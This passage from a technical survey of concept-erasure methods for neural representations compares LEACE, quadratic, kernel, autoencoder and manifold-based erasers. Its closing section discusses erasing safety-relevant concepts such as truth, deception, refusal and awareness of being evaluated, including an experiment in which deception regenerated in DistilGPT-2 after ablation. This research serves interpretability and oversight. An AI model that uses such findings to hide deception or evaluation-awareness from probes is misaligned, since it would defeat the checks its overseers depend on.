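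The researchers scrubbed part of speech from three LLaMA and four Pythia language models, using labels assigned by software. For each model, they fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and measured prediction error on another 4.2 million. As a control, they deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions at every layer. The table gives the error in bits per byte, with each model's parameter count above its column. The last row is the error from predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

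| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random subspaces | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

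*LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They probably do, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. After being scrubbed with LEACE, three of the Pythia models predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part of speech should predict better than that, so the edits must have disrupted other computations too. The random control can't rule this out. It deletes the same number of dimensions, but a few random directions out of thousands usually contain much less of the variance than the directions that separate nouns from verbs.

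The concept can also survive scrubbing in several ways. Each eraser removes only linear traces, so the MLP in the same block can convert a nonlinear remnant into linear form and use it before the next eraser acts. For example, scrubbing the weekend label from a weekday circle would leave the remaining coordinate available to every MLP. When the scrubbed label is each token's own part of speech, the erasers don't target information in a token's vector about its neighbours' parts of speech. The residual stream can also carry the concept to the output layer, because the erasers act only on the normalised inputs to the blocks.

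Sampling error is a minor problem by comparison. He and colleagues' estimate implies that erasing a yes/no concept using 4.2 million independent examples in 4,096 dimensions would leave a linear trace with an AUROC of at most about 0.52 if half of the tokens had the concept, and about 0.56 if only 2% did.

### Concepts behind a silent output

A concept can also disappear from a network's output while remaining in its hidden layers. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in small networks that compress 16 features into a hidden layer of four numbers and then reconstruct them. The features outnumber the hidden dimensions, so they have to share directions. In the main experiment, features A and B pointed in exactly opposite directions, so deleting B's direction also deleted A's.

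The paper calculates the cost of separating two features that almost share a direction. Let u and v be vectors of length 1 for A and B, and let ρ be their dot product, which is 1 or −1 if they lie on the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a matrix P keeps A intact and deletes B, so that Pu = u and Pv = 0. We can write u as

u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s

where s has length 1 and is at right angles to v. Applying P to both sides removes the first term and gives u = √(1 − ρ²) Ps. Since u has length 1, Ps must have length 1/√(1 − ρ²). The matrix therefore stretches some vectors by at least that factor, which is 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99. Any noise along s grows by the same factor. When ρ is 1 or −1, no such matrix exists.

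LEACE isn't guaranteed to preserve A, and in these networks it didn't. It reduced detection of B to chance, but A's mean squared error rose from 0.020 to 0.044, slightly worse than always predicting that A is absent. Training the output layer to suppress B also reduced the AUROC of B's output to chance, without changing A's error. The hidden layer still contained B, but the output layer's threshold hid it. Restoring only the bias of B's output raised that output's AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815.

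Replacing B's output with its absolute value failed, with an AUROC of 0.159. In the seasons example, points on both sides of zero belonged to the same class, but here the sign distinguishes B from A. Discarding it made the output respond more strongly to A.

Samanta and colleagues had frozen the hidden layer during suppression, so it could not have lost B. When they trained that layer too, B's contribution shrank to about 1% of its original length, and restoring the bias no longer helped. A linear probe on the hidden layer scored 0.511, close to chance, but a nonlinear probe based on decision trees still scored 0.722. The networks were tiny and the data artificial, and the researchers do not claim that large language models behave the same way.

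### What this means for tests of reliance

Amnesic probing tests whether performance falls after a concept is erased. The full version that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues describe also tests whether adding the information back restores performance. Barez and colleagues note that the method assumes the erasure procedure actually removes the information. The information must also stay removed, because if the next layer restores the concept, performance may hardly change even though the network depends on it.

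Rebuilding in later layers complicates one of the results in *LEACE*. The paper erased part of speech from BERT one layer at a time. Edits before layer 8 changed word prediction only mildly, and the edit at layer 11 caused the largest drop. *LEACE* concluded that the effect of part of speech on BERT's predictions is concentrated in layer 11. But BERT has 12 layers, so it has nine left to rebuild the concept after an edit at layer 3 and only one after an edit at layer 11. For visible words, *Amnesic Probing* found much more recovery after early edits than after late ones. Part of speech could therefore matter in early layers even if erasing it there does little harm. Both explanations fit the data, and probing the later layers after each LEACE edit would help decide between them.

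Zhang and colleagues found that a network used a galaxy's spread even though switching off the attention head that encoded it best had almost no effect. Without that head, which was in block 1, the explained variance in redshift changed by less than 0.2 percentage points, whatever the galaxy's spread. The other eleven heads together still contained the information. When the researchers instead replaced each galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the explained variance fell from 93.1% to 55.6%. The drop was largest for the most spread-out galaxies, as one would expect if the model uses spread.

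Language models may also undo edits more generally. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial vectors into Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Over successive layers, these vectors came to behave more like vectors from real text, which the researchers attribute mainly to the MLPs. They did not test erasure. A similar shift after erasure might restore the erased concept, but it might equally give the concept the wrong value.

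A null result, where erasure leaves performance unchanged, is more convincing if probes trained on every later layer also fail to detect the concept and if the edit covered every token that contained it. A fall in performance is easier to interpret because reconstruction can have hidden only part of the effect, but the experiment still needs a control for general damage.

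## Erasers built to remove nonlinear information

LEACE makes the class means equal and leaves every other difference between the classes in place. An eraser meant to stop nonlinear predictors must also equalise the covariances, the averages of many nonlinear features, or the whole distributions. One recent method, MANCE, instead trains a nonlinear probe, moves the representations until the probe fails, and then trains another. These methods remove more of the concept than LEACE does, but they also lose more information or dimensions, or take more computing time. Few of them have a proof that applies to a real network's representations.

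### Equal means and covariances

In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) extend the equal-means theorem to polynomials. They prove that if every product of up to N coordinates has the same average in each class, no polynomial predictor of degree N has a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess. The proof for linear predictors carries over because a polynomial is a weighted sum of such products. For N = 2, the condition is that all classes have the same mean and covariance matrix.

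Their eraser, QLEACE, meets this condition with the smallest possible edit. It applies a different function to each class i:

r_i(x) = A_i(x − m_i) + m̄, with A_i = Σ_i^(−½) (Σ_i^½ Σ̄ Σ_i^½)^½ Σ_i^(−½)

Here m_i and Σ_i are the mean and covariance matrix of class i, and m̄ is the overall mean. Σ̄ is the covariance matrix that all classes receive, chosen to minimise the total movement. In one dimension, the common standard deviation is the average of the classes' standard deviations. The earlier coordinate has mean 0 in both classes and a standard deviation of 1 in one and 3 in the other. If the classes are equally common, QLEACE doubles the values in the first class and multiplies those in the second by 2/3, so both end up with a standard deviation of 2. If both classes follow a bell curve, their distributions are now identical, so no classifier can recover the concept from this coordinate.

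With other distributions, the edited values can reveal the label. Suppose the original values were all whole numbers. After the edit, the first class contains only multiples of 2 and the second only multiples of 2/3, so any value that isn't a multiple of 2 must belong to the second class. Like Oracle LEACE, QLEACE uses the true label of every input and can therefore add information about that label. It also can't edit inputs whose labels are unknown.

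ALF-QLEACE, an approximate version, avoids both problems by treating every input alike. After applying LEACE, it finds the class whose covariance matrix differs most from the average, deletes the direction of greatest difference, and repeats. Each deletion removes one dimension from the data, and some quadratic information remains. CovMatch, the linear step that deletes two directions, works similarly. Quirke and Belrose also tried adjusting the data points directly by numerical optimisation, which produces an edited dataset but no eraser that can be applied to new inputs.

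To test these methods, they erased the class label from image datasets and trained new networks from scratch to predict it. The table gives description lengths for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after they rescaled every pixel to mean 0 and variance 1. Description length here is the area under the curve of validation loss against training set size, so a higher value means the label was harder to learn.

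| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Direct optimisation | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (early convolutional network) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (modern convolutional network) | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 (image transformer) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

QLEACE made the label much harder to learn for the two older designs but much easier for ConvNeXt, an effect Quirke and Belrose call backfiring. At first, the ConvNeXt and Swin networks learned more slowly from the QLEACE images than from any other version. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited images, because the networks had learned to use the information that the eraser added. Backfiring also occurred in every two- and three-layer MLP trained on another dataset,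 CIFARNet, so it doesn't require a sophisticated network.

ALF-QLEACE starts by applying LEACE and can't add information, yet in most of the experiments it slowed learning less than LEACE alone. The researchers suspected that deleting directions with very unequal variances makes the data easier to train on, but their test was inconclusive. They advise caution with all known quadratic erasers and consider LEACE the more reliable way to make a feature harder to learn.

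Even perfect quadratic erasure would leave parity intact on the circle of last digits, because the averages for odd and even digits first differ in products of five coordinates. A 768-dimensional representation has about 2.3 trillion such products, so equalising their averages one by one is infeasible.

### Erasing in a kernel's feature space

Kernels let us work with a very long list of features without writing it out. A kernel gives two points x and y a similarity κ(x, y) equal to the dot product of their feature lists, Φ(x) and Φ(y). For points in a plane, the kernel (1 + x·y)² corresponds to six features, apart from scale factors: a constant, the two coordinates, their squares and their product. The Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) corresponds to an infinite list.

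In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues apply the R-LACE game to these features instead of the original coordinates, so the projection deletes one direction of the feature space. The exact calculation takes time proportional to N⁴ for N training examples, which is impractical beyond a few hundred examples. They therefore approximate the kernel with far fewer features. The game produces edited features, but most applications need an ordinary vector, so the researchers also train a neural network to output a vector whose features are close to the edited ones.

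This protected gender against adversaries with the same kernel as the eraser, but adversaries with other kernels could still recover it. The circle of four seasons shows how this can happen. With the six features above, the averages for mild and extreme seasons differ only along the direction x² − y². Once the projection deletes this direction, spring has the features x = 1, y = 0, x² = ½ and y² = ½. No weighted sum of the edited features predicts whether a season is mild or extreme better than a constant guess. But the projection leaves x unchanged, and its absolute value separates mild from extreme seasons perfectly. The return to ordinary vectors is only approximate because no point has both x = 1 and x² = ½.

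Akbari and colleagues argue that linear erasure in a feature space blocks only adversaries that are linear in that space, and that it would guarantee independence only if the features were approximately normally distributed. The same objection applies to kSAL, the kernel version of SAL.

### Matching distributions with a projection

A stronger approach is to edit the vector and then calculate the features Φ(X̃) from the edited vector X̃. If the average of Φ(X̃) is the same in every class and the kernel is characteristic, as the Gaussian kernel is, then X̃ has the same distribution in every class and is therefore independent of the concept. In the seasons example, an adversary could use x only if it were part of the edited vector, and the difference in x² between classes would then make the averages of Φ(X̃) differ.

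The distance between two classes' average features is called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Its square is

MMD² = (average similarity within class 1) + (average similarity within class 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the classes)

where the kernel measures similarity. LEOPARD, the density-matching projection of Saillenfest and Lemberger, searches for an orthogonal projection that makes this number small. The engineer chooses how many dimensions, r, to keep. Training adjusts a d × r matrix U to minimise the MMD after projection with UUᵀ, plus a penalty that keeps U's columns perpendicular and of length 1. A final step replaces UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection, which can undo a little of the erasure.

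A small MMD doesn't ensure that the class means are exactly equal, so a cascaded version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE to make them equal. The projection that follows keeps them equal. The cascaded version therefore has the usual linear guarantee on the data used to fit it, but neither version has a nonlinear guarantee.

LEOPARD assumes that some flat subspace contains all the information about the concept. A circle or helix fits this assumption, but deleting its linear span also removes everything else stored there. On the BERT biographies, hiding gender almost completely required deleting hundreds of dimensions, which also removed much of the information about profession.

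### HSIC and Obliviator

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, replaces the projection with a neural network, which can bend the space as well as flatten it. The network minimises the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, a measure of dependence between two variables:

HSIC(X̃, Z) = ‖Cov(Φ(X̃), Ψ(Z))‖²

Φ and Ψ are the feature lists of two kernels, one for representations and one for labels, and the right-hand side is the sum of all the squared covariances between their features. If both lists contain only the original coordinates, HSIC is the sum of the squared entries of Σ_XZ, the matrix that LEACE sets to zero. The standard estimate from n examples is

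(1/n²) · trace(KHLH)

where K holds the similarity of every pair of representations and L that of every pair of labels. H subtracts averages and equals the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/n.

In the earlier example, x is −1, 0 or 1 and the label is x². With a linear kernel for each variable, HSIC is 0, like the covariance. Changing the kernel for x to the Gaussian exp(−(x − x′)²) raises HSIC to 0.038. If both kernels are characteristic, the true value of HSIC is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

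An estimate from a finite sample is harder to interpret, because it is usually above zero even for independent variables. Researchers therefore compare it with estimates from shuffled labels. If the estimate from the real labels isn't unusually high by comparison, the test hasn't detected a dependence, but a larger sample might reveal one.

HSIC can also be very small for a concept that a representation determines completely. If the ten possible last digits are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, each label is coded as +1 or −1, and the kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), HSIC is 0.175 for whether the digit is below 5 but only 0.0002 for whether it is even. Parity alternates between neighbouring digits, which this kernel treats as similar. With 1,000 examples of an unrelated label, the HSIC estimate would average about 0.0005 by chance. Akbari and colleagues assume that any dependence is smooth,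 but parity on this circle is far from smooth at the scale of the kernel.

Obliviator works in rounds, each with two steps:

1. Train a neural network to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept. The same training keeps HSIC high between the output and the information to preserve, namely the original representation, the input to this round and, if available, the task labels.
2. Find functions of the output that covary strongly with the information to preserve but not with any function of the concept in the kernel's feature space. Their values become the input to the next round.

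The method includes the second step because HSIC adds many kinds of dependence into one number, so training tends to sacrifice the weaker ones. Akbari and colleagues expect that doing everything in one round would give a poor solution.

A true HSIC of zero with characteristic kernels would guarantee independence, but training only lowers an estimate of it and can get stuck, so Obliviator's protection has to be measured. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* timed each round at 42 to 167 seconds on one H200 graphics processor, with up to 15 rounds in a run. Another drawback, which Avitan and colleagues point out, is that the output may have a different number of dimensions from the input, and then an engineer can't put it back into the network.

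### What perfect erasure must destroy

Some loss is unavoidable however good the eraser is. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper limit on what can remain. Let H(X) be the number of bits needed to specify a representation, H(X | Z) the number still needed by someone who knows the concept, and I(X; X̃) the number of bits that the edited version carries about the original. If X̃ is independent of Z, then

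I(X; X̃) ≤ H(X | Z)

The result assumes a finite set of possible representations, each belonging to only one value of the concept. Then H(X | Z) = H(X) − H(Z), so perfect erasure removes at least as many bits from the representation as the concept contains. For seven equally common days of the week, the minimum is 2.81 bits.

This limit is the same for any geometry, whether the days lie on a line, on a flat circle or on a curve that spans six dimensions. LEACE deletes all six of the curve's dimensions because its edit is linear, and a nonlinear eraser might in principle avoid part of that loss.

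When a concept is correlated with other information, erasing it perfectly can remove some of that information too. Suppose a dataset has equally many men and women, and 80% of the men are surgeons and 20% are nurses, while the proportions are reversed for women. A representation that records only gender and profession contains 1.72 bits, of which at most 0.72 can remain after gender is perfectly erased. One eraser reaches this limit by recording only whether each person has the more common profession for their gender. Its output is independent of gender, but it doesn't help predict profession unless one already knows the gender.

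An eraser that adds randomness can preserve more information about profession, but never all of it. If the edited representation hides gender completely, any profession classifier that uses it must predict "surgeon" equally often for men and for women. If that share is q, the classifier is wrong for at least |q − 0.8| of the men and |q − 0.2| of the women, an average of at least 30%. So no classifier can be more than 70% accurate, although the unedited representation allows 100%.

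Fully removing a concept therefore also destroys some of the wanted information correlated with it. An engineer can accept some leakage to keep more of that information, but *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows that every bit kept beyond H(X | Z) leaks at least one bit about the concept.

### Conditional autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that turns the input into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the input from it. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham give the decoder the concept label as well as the code. The encoder then has no need to store the concept, and training can penalise it for doing so:

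loss = ‖X − d(X̃, Z)‖² + λ · HSIC(X̃, Z)

where X̃ is the code, d is the decoder and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Their theorem applies to a code that meets two ideal conditions: the decoder rebuilds every input perfectly, and the code is independent of the concept. It assumes that each representation comes from the concept Z and everything else, U, that different pairs of Z and U never give the same representation, and that U is independent of Z. Then

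I(X; X̃) = H(X | Z) = H(U)

so the code keeps everything except the concept and reaches the upper limit on what perfect erasure can preserve. The proof is short. Because the code is a function of X and independent of Z, the information it carries about X is H(X | Z) − H(X | X̃, Z). The last term is what remains uncertain about the input given the code and the label, and perfect rebuilding makes it zero. (The paper proves this for discrete variables, although real representations are continuous.)

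The theorem is more useful as a statement about preservation than about removal, because it assumes that the concept has been removed. The proof does not show that training will produce an independent code, and Simai and colleagues state that it might not.

After erasing dialect from BERT's representations of tweets, they tested on unseen data whether the representations were independent of dialect. For each sample size, they ran the HSIC test with shuffled labels on 20 separate samples. Even if the representations were perfectly independent of dialect, about one test in 20 should reject independence by chance.

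| Dataset | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention task, unedited | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mention task, erased | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Sentiment task, unedited | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sentiment task, erased | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The table gives the number of samples in which the test detected a dependence. The erasure looks perfect with 1,000 tweets but clearly isn't with 5,000. The remaining dependence is weak, since HSIC had fallen by a factor of at least 84 on one dataset and 67 on the other. Still, an adversary with enough data could exploit it. On the mention task, a simple method that compares each tweet with its nearest neighbours identified the dialect 57.3% of the time, against a baseline of 50.1%. A neural network with four hidden layers was right only 52.9% of the time.

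The assumption that everything else is independent of the concept fails for most concepts people want to erase. Profession is correlated with gender, for example. When the researchers tested toxicity in text prompts, the topic alone predicted it with 71.4% accuracy, so any edit that preserves the topic leaves toxicity at least that predictable. They also generated artificial data with three hidden coordinates and a concept that depended on one of them to an adjustable degree. A nonlinear probe for the concept stayed near chance at every level of dependence. In this small example, training left the two unrelated coordinates almost perfectly readable, while the related one became gradually less readable as the dependence grew.

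On the BERT biographies, the strongest setting reduced a probe's accuracy on gender to 54.7%, one point above the baseline, and reduced accuracy on profession from 80.5% to 72.3%. When gender accuracy was about 56%, profession accuracy was about 74% with the autoencoder, compared with 56% for Obliviator without profession labels and 61% with them. The probes had five hidden layers, and the researchers reported the most accurate of three training runs. But for every method, they also reported only the best of five training runs of the eraser, so the results are probably somewhat better than those of a typical run.

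Training took about nine minutes on the BERT biographies, compared with 25 minutes for 15 rounds of Obliviator. The main drawback is that the code has only 512 numbers, so it can't be put directly back into the network. The decoder can turn it into a full-sized vector, but small errors add up. When the researchers replaced a language model's final-layer vectors with the decoder's output during text generation, the perplexity of the text (how unlikely it is according to the unedited model) rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Rebuilding the vectors without changing the concept did similar damage. With a larger code of 2,048 numbers, trained on more positions in the text, the perplexity fell to 10.9.

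### Editing along the manifold

MANCE keeps each representation at its original size and tries to keep it realistic. Avitan and colleagues start from the hypothesis that natural representations lie near a low-dimensional manifold, and that an edit which stays on it does less damage to other concepts than an equally effective edit in an arbitrary direction. For each representation x, one round works as follows:

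1. **Estimate the local tangent space.** Find the nearest neighbours of x among the unedited representations and calculate the main directions in which they vary. These directions span a flat approximation to the manifold near x. The number of directions is an estimate of the manifold's dimension, or 8 if the estimate is lower.
2. **Project the probe's gradient.** Take the gradient of a nonlinear probe, which is the direction in which a small movement of x changes the probe's prediction fastest. Keep only the part that lies in the tangent space, and give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more. Rescale the result to length 1 and call it û.
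3. **Take a capped step.** Replace x with x − λ(x·û)û, where λ is as large as possible without moving x by more than 10% of its average distance to its neighbours. A separate cap keeps λ at or below 64.

The full procedure runs for 60 rounds and retrains the probe from scratch every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious signal can expose another. The complete version, MANCE++, applies LEACE and CovMatch first.

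The step differs from ordinary gradient descent. With λ = 1 it would delete the component of x along û, but λ averaged about 29, which reverses the component and makes it about 28 times as large. The formula also gives the same result if û points the opposite way, so it doesn't ensure that the step lowers the probe's score, and the evidence that MANCE works is empirical.

That evidence comes from the benchmark with 13 language models and three concepts. Coverage is the number of settings, out of 39, in which a method stayed within the limit on lost control accuracy in at least one round. Average leakage includes only those settings, so a method can have low average leakage simply because it failed on the difficult ones. The last column of the table gives results for an ablation of MANCE++ without the tangent constraint.

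| Allowed fall in control accuracy | MANCE++: leakage (coverage) | Obliviator: leakage (coverage) | Without tangent constraint: leakage (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 (33) | 4.3 (39) | 5.7 (20) |
| 3 points | 0.0 (37) | 4.0 (39) | 9.8 (30) |
| 5 points | 0.0 (38) | 4.0 (39) | 10.0 (32) |
| 10 points | 0.0 (39) | 2.7 (39) | 9.8 (33) |

MANCE++ did best where the concept was most entangled with the control task. With a 5-point limit, it brought gender to within half a point of the baseline in 12 of 13 models, and Obliviator did so in none. This comparison is uncertain, though, because another table in the same paper lists Obliviator's coverage as only 13 to 19 settings.

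Coverage matters more for the photographs. When the controls were the five facial attributes most correlated with the erased one and the limit was 3 points, average leakage was 0.0 for Obliviator and 2.6 for MANCE++. But Obliviator's average covered only 15 of the 40 attributes, compared with 34 for MANCE++.

Avitan and colleagues credit the tangent constraint for the low leakage, since the ablation without it left 6 to 10 points. But the ablation both moved x along the full gradient and replaced the individually capped steps with a single λ of 29.31 for every representation. The distance moved is λ times the component of x along û, so the same λ can produce a much longer step in a different direction. Some of the damage may come from steps that were too long. An ablation that kept the cap and dropped only the projection would separate the two effects.

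The near-zero leakage also depends on the benchmark's small measuring probe, which had already missed gender information in Gemma 3 12B after LEACE. MANCE trained against similar networks, and the researchers picked the round, from up to 60, with leakage closest to zero on the test data. A more thorough adversary would probably recover more information, though nobody appears to have tried one on MANCE's output.

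MANCE was the slowest method in the benchmark's timing test. It took about eight minutes for one model and concept, compared with 20 to 24 seconds for Obliviator and under 4 seconds for LEACE. Obliviator's longer times elsewhere come from a much larger dataset. MANCE also has to search the stored representations for the neighbours of every new input.

MANCE's weak point for curved concepts is its estimate of the tangent space. Avitan and colleagues warn that this estimate gets worse where the manifold is strongly curved or the data are sparse, because a flat patch fits a curve only over short distances. The weekday ring could have both strong curvature and sparse data. If the nearest neighbours of a "Monday" vector are all "Monday" vectors too, the estimated tangent space describes how Mondays vary with context and may miss the direction that leads to Tuesday. MANCE handles concepts with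 more than two values by training one probe for each value, but the benchmark contains no such concepts, so it doesn't test cyclic ones.

### Guarantees and measurements

MANCE++ starts with LEACE but doesn't keep LEACE's guarantee, because its later steps move each point differently and can make the class means differ again. ALF-QLEACE and cascaded LEOPARD keep the guarantee because they follow LEACE with another projection. Every guarantee in the table applies to the data used to fit the eraser.

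| Method | What it tries to equalise | What is proved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLEACE | Means and covariances | No quadratic predictor beats a constant guess | Needs true labels and can add information about them |
| ALF-QLEACE | Means and the largest differences in covariance | Linear guardedness | One dimension for each direction deleted |
| Kernelized erasure | Averages of one kernel's features | Nothing for the final vectors | Other kernels recover the concept |
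| Cascaded LEOPARD | Whole distributions | Linear guardedness | Hundreds of dimensions for strong erasure |
| Obliviator | Whole distributions | Independence, if the true HSIC reaches zero | Slow rounds, and the output size may change |
| Conditional autoencoder | Whole distributions | Nothing but the concept is lost, if the code is independent and rebuilding is perfect | The code doesn't fit back into the network |
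| MANCE++ | Whatever its current probe detects | Nothing | Slow, and needs stored neighbours for new inputs |

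## What erasure can show about safety-relevant concepts

Most experiments so far have erased attributes such as gender, dialect and part of speech. Safety researchers want to use the same tools on concepts such as whether a statement is true or whether a prompt comes from a test. What they can learn depends on how the model represents the concept and on which claim they want the erasure to support.

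### Four claims

Someone who reports that "we erased the concept" may be making any of four claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A given linear classifier can't use the concept | Equal class means, and a test of that classifier on held-out data |
| The model's later layers can't use it | Linear and nonlinear probes at every later layer and token, and a behavioural test that is known to depend on the concept |
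| A newly trained probe can't recover it | Failure of several well-tuned nonlinear probes on held-out data |
| Further training can't restore it | Retraining, compared with the same training of a network that never had the concept |

LEACE's theorem supports only claims about linear classifiers. A linear classifier that compares its score with a cutoff still needs a separate test, because the theorem covers only average scores and convex losses.

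Each claim doesn't necessarily imply the ones above it. Later layers can copy the concept from other tokens even if no probe can recover it from the edited vector. Conversely, a new probe may find a nonlinear trace of the concept that the frozen later layers never use.

The claim about further training is the hardest to test. In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter language model. In each of ten cycles, Kapelko deleted up to 50 sparse-autoencoder features that responded to deceptive statements, then trained the model on deceptive statements for several epochs. The deception score fell after every deletion and recovered after every round of training. Meanwhile, perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5.

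Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network and regenerates, but the training data consisted entirely of deceptive statements, so the model may have learned deception again. A network that had never learned to deceive might have reached the same score just as quickly. The experiment also had no control that deleted random features, so some of the damage to the model's performance on ordinary text may have nothing to do with deception.

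### From "linearly erased" to "no longer knows"

LEACE edits vectors as they pass through the network but does not change the weights, so the model retains what it learned about the concept. The layers before the edit still compute the concept, and the layers after it will receive the concept again once someone switches the eraser off.

A researcher must rule out nonlinear remnants and copying from other tokens before concluding even that nothing after the edit can use the concept. Descriptions of the method often skip this step. For instance, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses LEACE to erase information about whether a text is politically inclined, and says this makes prediction "as good as random chance (50-50)". The theorem guarantees this only for linear predictors, and only when the two classes are equally common.

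Some edits that look like erasure don't even remove linear information. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) studies a soft filter that shrinks selected directions without deleting them. If a filter divides a coordinate by 100, a new probe can make the same predictions by giving that coordinate 100 times the weight. Across three models and seven concepts, new linear probes averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.893 both with and without the filter.

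Conversely, a successful probe does not prove that a model has learned the concept being probed. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) trained probes on image networks after unlearning, which is training meant to make a network forget chosen data. It also tested a "Retrain" baseline, which in this field means a network trained again without those data. On CIFAR-10, this baseline's recovery score was 83.3% with a linear probe and 86.7% with a small neural network. A network that never saw the data can hardly have remembered them. The probe learned the distinction from its own labels, using general features that the network had learned from other images.

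A successful probe shows that information about a concept is available in the representation. To show that the model had stored the concept, the probe must also score higher on that model than on a network that never learned the concept.

### How models represent these concepts

None of the concepts in the table is known to be cyclic.

| Concept | Geometry found so far | Nonlinear leakage after linear erasure |
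|---|---|---|
| Truth | Nearly one direction for simple facts, a subspace across negation and types of question | Apparently unmeasured |
| Deception | Different directions for different kinds of lie | Apparently unmeasured |
| Refusal | Several directions, or a cone | Apparently unmeasured |
| Awareness of evaluation | One direction that is partly informative | Apparently unmeasured |
| Hazardous knowledge | No agreed geometry | Apparently unmeasured in language models |

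The closest measurements come from a benchmark by Avitan and colleagues that included sycophancy and the safety of chatbot responses. Linear methods removed nearly all of the sycophancy signal in most models but left much of the safety signal.

There is some evidence that other safety-related concepts have curved representations. The distorted distances described earlier also appeared for corrigibility and self-awareness, and Raval and colleagues found that steering two small models along a polynomial curve changed behaviour more reliably than steering them in a straight line. This is a reason to look for curved representations of these concepts, but the curved method might do better only because it is more flexible.

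### Truth and deception

A single direction captures truth best when the sentences are simple. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For 45 pairs of common facts in the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main direction of the differences between paired representations separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.938, while a linear probe on the full representation reached 0.989. On a mixture of two harder datasets, the single direction reached only 0.638 and the full probe 0.841.

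Vicidomini retracts an earlier version's interpretation of truth as an angle in a plane, with false statements rotated away from true ones. Adding a second direction didn't improve classification, and artificial data with no rotation produced the same apparent effect. A point that moves from the positive to the negative side of an axis has also turned through 180°, so an angle can separate the classes even if the data lie on a line.

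A second dimension appears when some sentences are negated. An axis fitted on affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked negated sentences almost entirely backwards.

This geometry would let truth survive linear erasure. Let t_A be the difference between the average true and false affirmative sentence, and t_N the same difference for negated sentences. If half of the sentences are negated in each class, the overall difference between true and false is

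(t_A + t_N)/2

and LEACE deletes only this direction. Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 between t_A and t_N. If the two vectors are equally long, an orthogonal projection that deletes their sum removes (1 − 0.415)/2, or 29%, of the squared distance between true and false affirmative sentences. The other 71% remains. Along the remaining direction, true sentences lie on one side if they are affirmative and on the other if they are negated. A linear probe on the mixture finds nothing, but anyone who checks for the word "not" can still tell true from false. This is a calculation from the reported angle, and nobody seems to have run the experiment.

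Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, provide the best evidence that linear erasure works for truth. They studied correct and incorrect answers in 11 models. Classification worked best in a subspace of two to eight dimensions, and kernel and nearest-neighbour classifiers came within 0.02 AUROC of a linear probe. They conclude that correct and incorrect answers differ mainly in their means, which is the difference that LEACE deletes. Erasure with R-LACE lowered detection to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models they tested.

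However, even if linear and nonlinear classifiers perform equally well before erasure, they may not afterwards. A linear classifier also worked well on the gendered word vectors described earlier, yet nonlinear probes could still detect gender after linear erasure. The difference in means can hide weaker signals that a nonlinear probe can use once erasure removes that difference.

Successful erasure doesn't show how many dimensions a concept has, either. Cho and colleagues point out that deleting one direction is always enough to block linear probes for a yes/no concept, whether the model uses one dimension or eight. They therefore ran a separate test in which they swapped a k-dimensional part of the representation between a correct and an incorrect answer and checked whether the prediction flipped. The swap worked best with one to five dimensions.

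Models also seem to represent truth along different directions for different questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks point at roughly right angles. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions from three benchmarks in five models, and no two had a cosine above 0.31. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the directions also depend on the layer, the type of task and the prompt instructions.

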